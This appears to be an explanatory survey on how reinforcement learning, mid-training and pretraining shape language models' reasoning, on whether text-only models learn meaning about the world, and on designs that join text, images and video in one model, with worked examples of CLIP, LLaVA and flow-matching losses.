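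*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The paper compared base and reinforcement-trained versions of openly available models on mathematics, code, and mathematics with pictures. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the rate with 256 attempts steadily fell.

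Guessing is a poor explanation for the base model's correct answers, even when it gets hundreds of attempts. The team read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 such problems that the base model solved, at least one solution was sound. Guessing also doesn't explain the results on code well, because a random program almost never passes all its tests.

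Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. For two competition problems, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to 16 solutions by the trained model, and found that these were among the kinds of solution the base model was already likely to write. This test covered only two problems, but given enough attempts, the base model could solve nearly every problem in the same competition that the trained model could. They conclude that current methods don't give a model new patterns of reasoning.

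Distillation, in which a student model learns to predict the written reasoning of a stronger teacher, did extend what a model could solve. A model trained this way on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, clearly beat its base model across the range of attempts allowed per problem. This gain can't be credited to prediction alone, because R1 had acquired its way of reasoning partly through reinforcement learning.

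The results don't show that reinforcement learning adds nothing, because making correct steps more likely can matter a lot on a long task, where small gains at each step multiply. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 100-step proof about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it more than once in three. In principle the weaker model could also find the proof, but somebody would have to pay for tens of thousands of attempts and have a way to recognise the successful one. A proof checker can do that for mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan.

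### When reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would change their result, and other researchers soon argued that it does. Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it got. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that giving a model problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can also take it beyond the abilities of its base model.

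For example, suppose a hard problem requires two skills, and the base model uses each one correctly 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, which is too rare for reinforcement learning to get started. If training on easier problems raises each skill to 50%, the model will solve the hard problem about one time in four and can start learning from it directly. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on k, the number of attempts allowed, because the base model would almost certainly fail with 128 attempts and almost certainly succeed with 100,000.

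Controlled experiments can go further, because their designers decide exactly what a model sees in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used problems graded by the number of operations they require. If pretraining had included a modest number of problems with 7 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on harder problems, with 15 to 20 operations, by more than 22 points. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, had found a decline when models were given many attempts. Reinforcement learning added little if pretraining had already covered the difficult problems well.

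The two findings are compatible if reinforcement learning helps a model solve new problems mainly in areas where it is already partly competent. A model that can already solve most of its training problems has few new solutions to find, so training mainly makes it settle on one way of solving them. This explanation is plausible for the models that Yue and colleagues tested, several of which were trained on standard sets of mathematics problems, but their experiments did not test it.

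### What pretraining has to provide

Many developers now add mid-training, a further round of prediction on selected data, between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives a typical size of 100 to 500 billion tokens, with extra weight on science, mathematics and code. The method is still self-supervised, but the choice of data, like a caption, reflects human judgement about what matters, so its success doesn't show that prediction on unselected text would be enough.

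*PRISM* (2026) measured what each training stage contributes across six families of models. The average score on six tests started below 12 points. Mid-training added 14 to 18 points, and reinforcement learning then added another 8 to 12. These gains can't be used to divide the credit between the two stages, because the effect of reinforcement learning depended on mid-training. Without mid-training, reinforcement learning helped much less, and most models stayed near zero on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Adding science to the mid-training data also raised scores on a difficult science test by 17 to 28 points, but only once reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, one model gradually learned to solve prompts that it had at first been unable to solve.

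The survey reports a similar contrast from an experiment called OctoThinker. One recipe for reinforcement learning greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but failed entirely on Meta's Llama. According to the survey, Qwen's mid-training had included a lot of worked reasoning, and the model already tended to check and correct itself, which the rewards could strengthen. The survey reports that size and architecture did not explain the difference.

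Researchers can supply such habits deliberately. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had stopped improving under reinforcement learning, but continued to improve after further pretraining (mid-training) on text rich in particular reasoning behaviours. The paper argues that developers should choose mid-training data for the skills that later training will need, not just for the model's scores immediately after mid-training. A model whose scores don't rise after mid-training could still gain more from later training.

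Chess shows the trade-off most clearly, because a computer can check moves and a developer can control how much play a network has seen. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. The lower a network's loss after pretraining, the better it played after reinforcement learning, and networks with more pretraining data also improved faster during it. Networks that began reinforcement learning early, after weak pretraining, gained little. But as the total budget grew, the best split gave a larger fraction to reinforcement learning. The paper also found that reinforcement learning can make mistakes worse in harder positions, by strengthening a wrong move the network already favoured.

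If these results carry over to large language models, both sides of the dispute are partly right. Better prediction raises the level that reinforcement learning can reach, which supports the view that prediction is the foundation. The growing share of computation for reinforcement learning means that prediction is not always the best use of extra computation. But chess is a closed game with fixed rules, so the best proportions for a general model could be very different.

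Training may not stay divided into stages. The chess study suggests alternating between prediction and reinforcement learning, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares separate stages with unified training that mixes mid-training data into pretraining or reinforcement learning. It would be even harder to tell which method produced an ability in a model trained like that.

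### The case for learning from experience

Some researchers think it is a mistake to start from human data, however well reinforcement learning builds on it. Two of them are David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that training on human data has given language models a "sweeping level of generality", but they expect superhuman abilities to come from agents that learn mainly from their own experience.

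They argue that a model trained to predict human text gets the lowest loss by matching the probabilities of what people write, including their errors and ignorance, so the training itself doesn't favour ideas that no one has had. An agent that acts and sees the consequences can discover that a widely held belief is wrong, and it can keep producing new data as it improves, whereas the supply of human text is limited. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that Silver sees language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a video Sutton uses to illustrate learning from experience, in which an infant crawls around a play area and examines toys. Sutton thinks people create new knowledge through experience, unlike models trained on a fixed collection of text and images.

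Games provide the best evidence. The original AlphaGo began by imitating human players. In 2017 Silver's team showed that human examples were unnecessary, at least in Go. Their AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Even for pure imitation, the ceiling is less firm than the argument suggests. A network that learns from thousands of mediocre chess players may play better than any of them, because they make different mistakes and the most probable move is often a good one that many of them found. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* lists this effect, called transcendence, among the questions its chess set-up could help study. But it is hard to see how averaging could produce a move that none of the players would have considered.

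When Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, it had no human proof to copy, so a system that begins with human data can produce new knowledge. Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that Claude had also learned from consequences, through reinforcement learning. That reply defends the claim that imitation alone has limits, but not the stronger claim that a model has to avoid human data to get past them.

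The main objection to starting without human data is that random text almost never earns a reward. In Go, even random play ends with a winner and a loser, so a beginner gets feedback from every game. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of writing one particular 20-token solution at random is one in 10^100. A pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 would write the same solution about once in 87 attempts, often enough to learn from the reward. The weak results from chess networks with little pretraining, and from language models without mid-training, also support this objection.

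This calculation is a weaker objection to a system that doesn't start with mathematics. Silver founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build what its investors call a superlearner. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe it as learning everything from its own experience, from basic motor skills upwards, with "No pre-training. No imitation." It would learn "in a world built to teach it", which would presumably offer simple tasks with frequent rewards first. The announcement also suggests that the system could rediscover language, science and mathematics, so it would have to find for itself much of what a language model gets from pretraining.

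Silver and Sutton's prediction that experience will become the main source of improvement could hold even if systems are still pretrained. The chess study is consistent with it, since the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew. Silver's company is pursuing the more radical version, which leaves out pretraining. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues by September. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II after first learning from records of human games. Kahn describes the company's method but reports no results.

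## Can a model learn about the world from text alone?

A language model can learn a surprising amount about the world from text alone, including which colours look alike, how directions relate to one another, and ways of reasoning that later help it with pictures. It learns much less about visual details that people rarely write down. Whether its words mean anything, in the sense of referring to real objects such as cups and coconuts, is a separate dispute that no experiment so far can settle.

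### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something in themselves, and not just to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his illustration, in which someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

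Harnad's own solution was to tie a basic set of symbols to the senses. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he thought a system could then build the rest of a language by combining those symbols. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn what a zebra is from one sentence. On this view, text can teach most of a language, provided something other than text first gives a few words their meaning.

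In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict the replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well. Then the islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help her.

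The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language. For Bender and Koller, that something is what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A collection of text contains only words.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.

If all three premises are true, no amount of training on text alone can teach meaning. Bender and Koller support the third premise with an example from programming. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does with its inputs. They argue that it would be absurd to expect this model to run a program correctly. They accept that real code collections include tests that list inputs with their expected outputs, but they count those tests as partial grounding.

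Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. Some dispute the first because meaning might depend mainly on relations among words, and the third because words might carry usable information about the world that led people to write them.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail in practice, a prediction that has held up poorly. When they gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the bear emergency as a prompt, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Good answers don't refute the argument about meaning, since Bender and Koller hold that the reader supplies the meaning. Today's chatbots are also poor tests of what a model can learn from text alone, because they have trained on more than text. For example, reinforcement learning that runs a model's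 code and rewards correct results provides feedback from execution, which the Java example leaves out.

### Two replies

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects the first premise as Bender and Koller use it, and argues that a concept gets its meaning largely from how it relates to other concepts. Its best example is the postage stamp, which could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. It is a stamp roughly because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. These relations are common in ordinary text. People can also reason well about perpetual motion machines, although none can exist for the phrase to refer to.

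They think a model can recover these roles because human concepts produced the text, much as a scientist can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. But this kind of inference can fail. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted them almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity.

Piantadosi and Hill concede that reference matters for some concepts, that the octopus lacks parts of a concept's role such as physical appearance, and that the most human-like understanding may require perception and action. They argue that a system can have partial meaning, which grows richer as it learns more relations.

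The main objection is that a network of relations can be perfectly coherent without being about anything in particular. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that indefinitely many coherent networks are possible, so something has to pick out the one that fits our world. They therefore still require a link to the world, and ask whether a language model could have one without senses.

They answer by distinguishing the different things people call grounding. A word can be linked to sensory data, to other words, to what two speakers both take for granted, or to entries in a database. They argue that each of these links connects one representation to another, which leaves open what makes the second one about anything in the world. A camera gives a network more numbers, but it is no more obvious what makes those numbers about a cup. They conclude that only reference, a connection to the thing itself,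 solves the problem, so adding images to a model isn't enough on its own.

Philosophical theories of how thoughts come to be about things suggest two conditions, one of which is a causal connection that carries information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because the word reached them through other people, some of whom had dealt with the material. A language model could be another link in that chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen a similar argument that models may inherit reference from the community whose text they learn.

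The other condition is a history of learning that gives an internal state a function it can fail to perform. On these theories, a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Next-token prediction is a weak source of such a function, because a model that fluently continues a false sentence has predicted well. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better source in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, and that depends on the world.

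This case is awkward support for the claim that self-supervision is enough, because its strongest part rests on post-training. For prediction alone, its proponents offer only tentative examples, such as game records, where predicting the next move may require learning the rules. They also do not claim that models understand anything, and they accept that text carries much less information about the world than a full record of what people see and do would.

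Human feedback is also an imperfect link to the truth, because raters reward answers they believe, so a model can learn to repeat their mistakes. But teachers pass on mistakes to their pupils too, and we don't usually conclude that the pupils' words refer to nothing.

### What text teaches about colour, space and pictures

Experiments can test how much of the world's structure a text-trained model has learned without first defining meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 study in which Patel and Pavlick did this with directions and colours. Patel and Pavlick built small grid worlds out of text characters, in which the position of one special character showed what a word such as "left" or "northeast" meant. They gave the models examples for a few of the words, then tested them on new grids and related words. GPT-3, the largest model in the study, could do this, but the smaller ones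 could not.

The most informative version used rotated worlds, in which the words no longer matched their usual directions. Memorising ordinary statements about north and south from the web would not help much here. GPT-3 still generalised, which suggests that it had learned how the directions relate to each other. In the colour test, the models saw the numerical codes for a few colours, such as [255; 0; 0] for red, and had to produce codes for others. GPT-3 did well at this too.

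Piantadosi and Hill take results like these as a sign that the models already had the right relations. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that the examples in the prompt supply the link that the octopus lacked. Both readings fit the data. A few examples could not teach the layout of colour space on their own, so most of it must have come from text, but the model learned from the examples which codes to attach to it.

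Language models can also write programs that produce pictures of objects and scenes. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision models trained on such pictures then worked on real photographs.

Han and colleagues studied which kinds of text teach a language model things that later help it interpret images. In most experiments, they trained models with 3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, varying the mixture of text. They then attached a separately trained vision network to each model, trained the combined system on pictures with captions and questions, and tested it on 16 sets of visual questions.

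Text about how things look helped, but a small amount was nearly as good as a large one. Text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept helping until it made up about three-quarters of the mixture. The best mixture in one search had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, but the differences were modest, with every mixture in that search scoring between 30.7 and 32.7. In a larger test with a trillion tokens of text, a mixture chosen partly for vision scored 38.6, compared with 37.3 for one chosen for language.

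The benefit for reasoning appeared with three different vision networks, so it probably came from the language model. Recognising things and reading text in pictures depended more on the vision network and later training with images. Varied web text helped most with these skills, especially with noticing smaller objects.

These results show that some text makes learning from images easier. They don't show that a text-only model can see, because the team measured the scores after training with images. Even then, the reasoning was often poor. When the share of code-related reasoning text rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the model's explanations that another AI model judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to only 9.5%. A model can also guess the answers to some visual questions from the wording, and the team developed a form of training without pictures partly to expose this.

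*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) follows the same logic but mixes text and visual data from the start. It held the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Every measure of visual ability improved, even the loss on generating images without captions, a task that involves no words. But the models with more text also trained for longer overall, which could account for part of the gain.

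### Do models of text and images converge?

One explanation for these results is that text and images are records of the same world, so models that learn either one well organise things in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalise this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, which here correspond to text and images.

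"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Some contrastive methods learn to tell pairs of things that occur close together from random pairs. At best, such a method learns a similarity between *a* and *b* that equals, up to a constant:

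log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

P(a) is how often *a* occurs, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near *b*. If cups appear in 1% of all scenes but in 20% of scenes with a saucer, the similarity of cup and saucer is ln 20, or about 3.0. If every event had exactly one picture and one sentence, with nothing lost, the counts and therefore the similarities would be the same for pictures and sentences.

Real data are messier, since a picture can have many good captions and, as Huh and colleagues admit, a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. The prediction roughly holds for colours, at least. Arranging colours by how often they occur together in photographs, or colour words by how often they occur together in text, gives a layout close to the one people perceive.

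A nearest-neighbour test compares whole models. A vision model processes a set of pictures and a language model processes their captions. For each picture-caption pair, the test lists the *k* most similar pairs according to each model and records the fraction that appears in both lists. The score is the average of these fractions over all pairs.

In an invented example with *k* = 1, the collection starts with a cup, a mug, a dog and a wolf. A bowl, a cat and a fox are then added.

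| Item | Nearest picture, 4 items | Nearest caption, 4 items | Nearest picture, 7 items | Nearest caption, 7 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | mug | mug | bowl | mug |
| Mug | cup | cup | cup | cup |
| Dog | wolf | wolf | wolf | cat |
| Wolf | dog | dog | dog | fox |

With four items, the models agree every time and the score is 1. With seven, they agree only about the mug, and the score for the original four items falls to 0.25. The dog, for example, looks more like the wolf, but people write about dogs and cats in similar ways. Neither model has become worse, and both still separate crockery from animals.

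Huh and colleagues took 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the top score was only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The team left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

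### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mostly found real agreement between models, but of a more limited kind than the hypothesis claims. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can seem more alike just because they are larger. Some similarity measures rise when representations contain more numbers. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, which gives more chances for a high score, and researchers usually report the best match.

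To correct for this, they took 204 pairs of vision and language models, shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures of the overall arrangement. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. This suggests that the models' representations became more alike in which items are close together, but not in how close those items are.

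Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) challenge even this limited version in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They kept the 1,024 original items as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, as in the invented example. With 15 million pictures and captions, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model might now pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

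The size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop in agreement, because pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept agreeing in larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. So the models share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently. Richer captions and stronger language models did not close the gap, and the gains from better language ability levelled off in recent models.

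The local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found may also be coarser than it looks, because the ten nearest items out of about a thousand are often just other members of the same broad category.

Supporters remain confident. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", although it acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the models are converging on. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that researchers can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models by choosing different pictures, so an agreement score depends on the test set as well as the models. The two sides disagree partly about what "convergence" means. The models' representations are far more similar than chance would produce, but they are also far from identical.

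### From structure to meaning

In all of these tests, people supply the link between words and things. Patel and Pavlick gave examples in the prompt, Han and colleagues trained their models with pictures, and the nearest-neighbour studies began with pictures that already had captions. The tests therefore measure how much structure a model has learned from text, and sometimes how little extra help it needs to use that structure elsewhere.

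The rotated grids show why structure alone can't determine what a model's words refer to. GPT-3 could fit its direction words to a rotated world, so the relations it had learned from text were compatible with more than one way of matching words to directions, and the examples determined which one it used. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that some mapping between two sets of things is always easy to find, so they also require a causal connection and a history of learning.

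Huh and colleagues compare this question to one William Molyneux asked in 1688, whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart just by looking. Studies of children who gained sight suggest that they can't do so at first but learn quickly. If text-trained models are similar, pictures would mainly help a model learn the same things from less data. That is plausible for colours and broad categories, but less so for the pose of a particular car, because most captions don't mention it.

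Researchers who agree about all these results could still disagree about what meaning is. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Models have improved greatly since then, but better performance can't settle whether to define meaning by relations among concepts or to require a link to the things those concepts refer to.

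## How are text, images, video and sound joined in one model?

Developers join different kinds of data by turning each into lists of numbers that a network can compare or process together. They can train two networks to give a picture and its caption similar representations, connect a trained vision network to a trained language model, or train one network on text and pictures from the start. A photograph of a broken cup with the caption "a cup falls and breaks on the kitchen floor" can illustrate how these designs differ.

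### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP's two networks, one for pictures and one for text, produce lists of the same length, scaled so that the similarity between any two lists lies between −1 and 1. In training, CLIP receives a batch of N pictures with their N captions. It has to pick out the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the loss as:

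L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( e^(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( e^(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

Here xᵢ is the representation of picture i, yᵢ is the representation of its caption, and xᵢ·yᵢ is their similarity. The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for picture i, and the second is the probability of choosing the right picture for caption i. The network learns the number t, which controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

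Suppose a batch holds only the cup and a dog, t is 10, and the similarities are these:

| | Cup caption | Dog caption |
|---|---|---|
| Cup picture | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Dog picture | 0.4 | 0.7 |

For the cup picture, the probability of the right caption is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), or 0.88. For the dog picture, it is 0.95. The probability of the right picture is 0.98 for the cup caption and 0.73 for the dog caption. The loss is the average of the four negative logarithms, about 0.13, compared with 0.69 for a network that gives both options equal probability. Most of the loss comes from the dog caption, which is nearly as similar to the cup picture as to its own, so the next adjustment will mainly reduce the similarity between the dog caption and the cup picture.

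CLIP was trained to match images with their captions in batches of 32,768 pairs. Radford and colleagues had first tried training a network to write each caption word for word. The exact words are hard to guess, since someone could caption a photo of a broken cup "a broken cup" or "there goes my favourite mug". That network learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted the caption's words in no particular order. Replacing the simpler network's word prediction with matching made learning another four times as efficient.

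The loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, even if the batch contains a second broken cup. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is imperfect. Their version, SigLIP, classifies each possible pair separately as a match or not, which saves memory but keeps the same assumption. They also found little further benefit from batches larger than about 32,000 pairs.

CLIP can choose among captions it is given, but it needs a language model to write one or to answer a question about an image.

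### Connecting a vision network to a language model

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), an early example of late fusion, connected a vision network trained to match images with text, like CLIP's, to the language model Chinchilla. Both networks stayed frozen, so further training changed only the parts added to connect them. One of these parts condensed any picture or video into 64 visual tokens. The others were new layers, inserted between Chinchilla's own, that let the language model use those tokens.

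Adding untrained layers to a working language model could easily damage it. Flamingo avoids this by multiplying the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α starts at zero. Since tanh(0) is zero, the model initially produces exactly what the original language model, Chinchilla, would, and visual information enters only as training changes α. On 6 of 16 tasks, Flamingo with 32 examples in its prompt beat the best systems fine-tuned for that task.

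A year later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, presented LLaVA, which had a much simpler connection:

H = W · Z

Z is the grid of representations that CLIP's vision network produces from the cup photograph. W is a matrix of adjustable numbers, and H is a sequence of visual tokens, each as long as the language model's representation of a word. The language model then processes these tokens as if they were extra words in the prompt.

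Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned pictures. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about pictures. A text-only version of GPT-4 generated these examples from captions and the coordinates of objects. If no caption mentioned that the cup's handle had survived, the examples could include that detail only by chance.

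Late fusion needs less new training because it reuses networks that are already trained. Its main weakness is that the language model gets only the information the vision network has kept. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured what each layer keeps in SigLIP 2, a successor to SigLIP. A probe's accuracy at naming ImageNet objects rose from 12.8% at the first layer to 86.3% at the last. Over the same layers, the squared error in rebuilding the picture from the representations grew roughly sevenfold, so the last layer would be much better for recognising a cup than for tracing a crack in it.

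Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, add that the two networks learned from different data for different purposes, so neither could adapt to the other during training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* similarly argues that late fusion forces visual information into a space already shaped by language.

### Pictures as a vocabulary

Native pretraining instead trains the main network on text and pictures together from the start. The simplest way is to convert pictures into discrete tokens, like those used for text, as Meta's Chameleon did in 2024. A separate network, the tokenizer, encodes each small patch of the photograph as a list of numbers, finds the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and uses that entry's number as the token. The cup photograph might become a sequence that starts "5012, 88, 14207", with the caption following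 the last image token. The main network learns to predict the next token across both the image and the text.

If the caption comes before the picture, the network learns to produce a picture from words. If the picture comes first, it learns to describe the picture.

*Emu3* (2024) took this approach further by using only next-token prediction to pretrain on text, images and video. Its tokenizer turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768 entries. Each token carries at most 15 bits, so the picture takes up about 61,000 bits, roughly a hundredth of its uncompressed size. Much of what is lost is repetition or noise, but useful detail can go too. If the codebook has no good entry for a hairline crack, for example, the tokenizer will smooth the crack away. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, calls the tokenizer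 the bottleneck of such designs because it fixes what is discarded before the main network starts learning.

Pictures also take up far more of the sequence than their captions. The cup's caption has about ten tokens, and its picture has about 400 times as many. The Emu3 team halved the weight of visual tokens in the loss to keep them from dominating training.

### Predicting words and removing noise

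The alternative is to keep each patch as a list of continuous numbers, without a codebook. Ordinary next-token prediction then fails, because the network cannot assign a probability to every possible list. *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) solved this by training one transformer both to predict the next token of text and to remove noise added to pictures during training. The loss is the text error plus five times the picture error.

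Tong and colleagues use a later version of the same design. Its combined loss is:

L = λ_LM · L_LM + λ_flow · L_flow

L_LM is the text loss and L_flow is the picture loss. The weights λ_LM and λ_flow, normally 1.0 and 3.0, set how much each loss counts. They have to be chosen because the text loss measures how improbable the words are and the picture loss measures squared distances, so the two have no common unit.

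The text loss is the usual one:

L_LM = −Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x_<i)

Here xᵢ is the i-th text token, x_<i is everything before it, and p_θ is the probability the network assigns to xᵢ. The subscript θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers.

For the picture loss, called flow matching, the training program first mixes the picture with noise:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + t z₀

z₀ is the clean picture, encoded as lists of numbers, and ε is random noise of the same size. The number t, drawn at random for each picture, says how far the mixture has come from noise to picture. At t = 0 the mixture z_t is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean picture. The loss is:

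L_flow = E ‖ v_θ(z_t, t, context) − (z₀ − ε) ‖²

The network takes the mixture, t and the context, which may include the caption, and predicts v_θ, the direction and speed of travel from noise to picture. The correct value is z₀ − ε. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of squared errors over all the numbers in the picture, and E means the average over many pictures, noise samples and values of t.

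For example, suppose one number from the cup photograph has a clean value of 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25, and the correct velocity is 2 − (−1) = 3. A prediction of 2.5 would have a squared error of 0.25. Moving from −0.25 at the correct velocity for the remaining 0.75 gives −0.25 + 0.75 × 3 = 2, the clean value.

To draw a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and repeats the prediction over 25 steps, changing the image slightly each time. In the early steps, the noise contains almost no information about what the picture should show, so most of the guidance comes from the caption.

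Zhou and colleagues compared this design with Chameleon's, using the same data and computation. Transfusion matched the image quality of a 7-billion-parameter Chameleon-style model with about a thirty-fourth of the computation. It matched that model on text with half to three-fifths of the computation, although both designs handle text in the same way. Discrete tokens explain only part of the difference on text. Chameleon also changed the architecture to keep training stable, and in a smaller test this change caused about half of the decline in text prediction.

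Discrete tokens remain a serious option. *Emu3*, published a month after *Transfusion*, reports a score of 0.66 on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, compared with 0.63 for Transfusion. However, GPT-4V first expanded the short prompts for Emu3, and the two models were trained on different data.

In Tong and colleagues' default set-up, z₀ is the output of a frozen SigLIP 2 rather than an encoding designed to preserve pixels. The network therefore denoises representations, and a separate decoder turns the result into an image.

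### How words and patches affect each other

In all the transformer designs, text and pictures influence each other through attention. For each token, the network scores the other tokens it is allowed to use, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from each of those tokens according to its weight. Suppose the model has written "a cup falls and breaks on the kitchen" and can use four image patches. If the patch showing floor tiles scores 2 points higher than each of the others, it gets 71% of the weight, and the word "floor" becomes more likely.

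A rule called a mask determines which other tokens each token can use. In Transfusion, a word can use only what came before it, as in an ordinary language model. An image patch can also use every other patch in the same picture, because a picture has no natural reading order. When Zhou and colleagues removed this exception from a version with a simple input layer, a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones rose from 20.3 to 61.3.

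Because of the mask, information flows only one way between a caption and its picture in any single example. When the caption comes first, the model can use the words to process the image patches, but not the reverse. Zhou and colleagues put the caption first 80% of the time, expecting that the model would need more training to generate images than to describe them. In the other examples, the picture came first and the model had to predict the caption from a noisy image. Captions improved when the team limited the noise to half the usual range.

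After each attention step, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. When text and pictures share this network's limited capacity, changes that help with image patches may hurt with words. Tong and colleagues therefore gave each modality its own feed-forward networks and kept attention shared. Their model has 2.3 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion for any one token, the same number as a model with one shared set of these networks. Results improved for both text and pictures.

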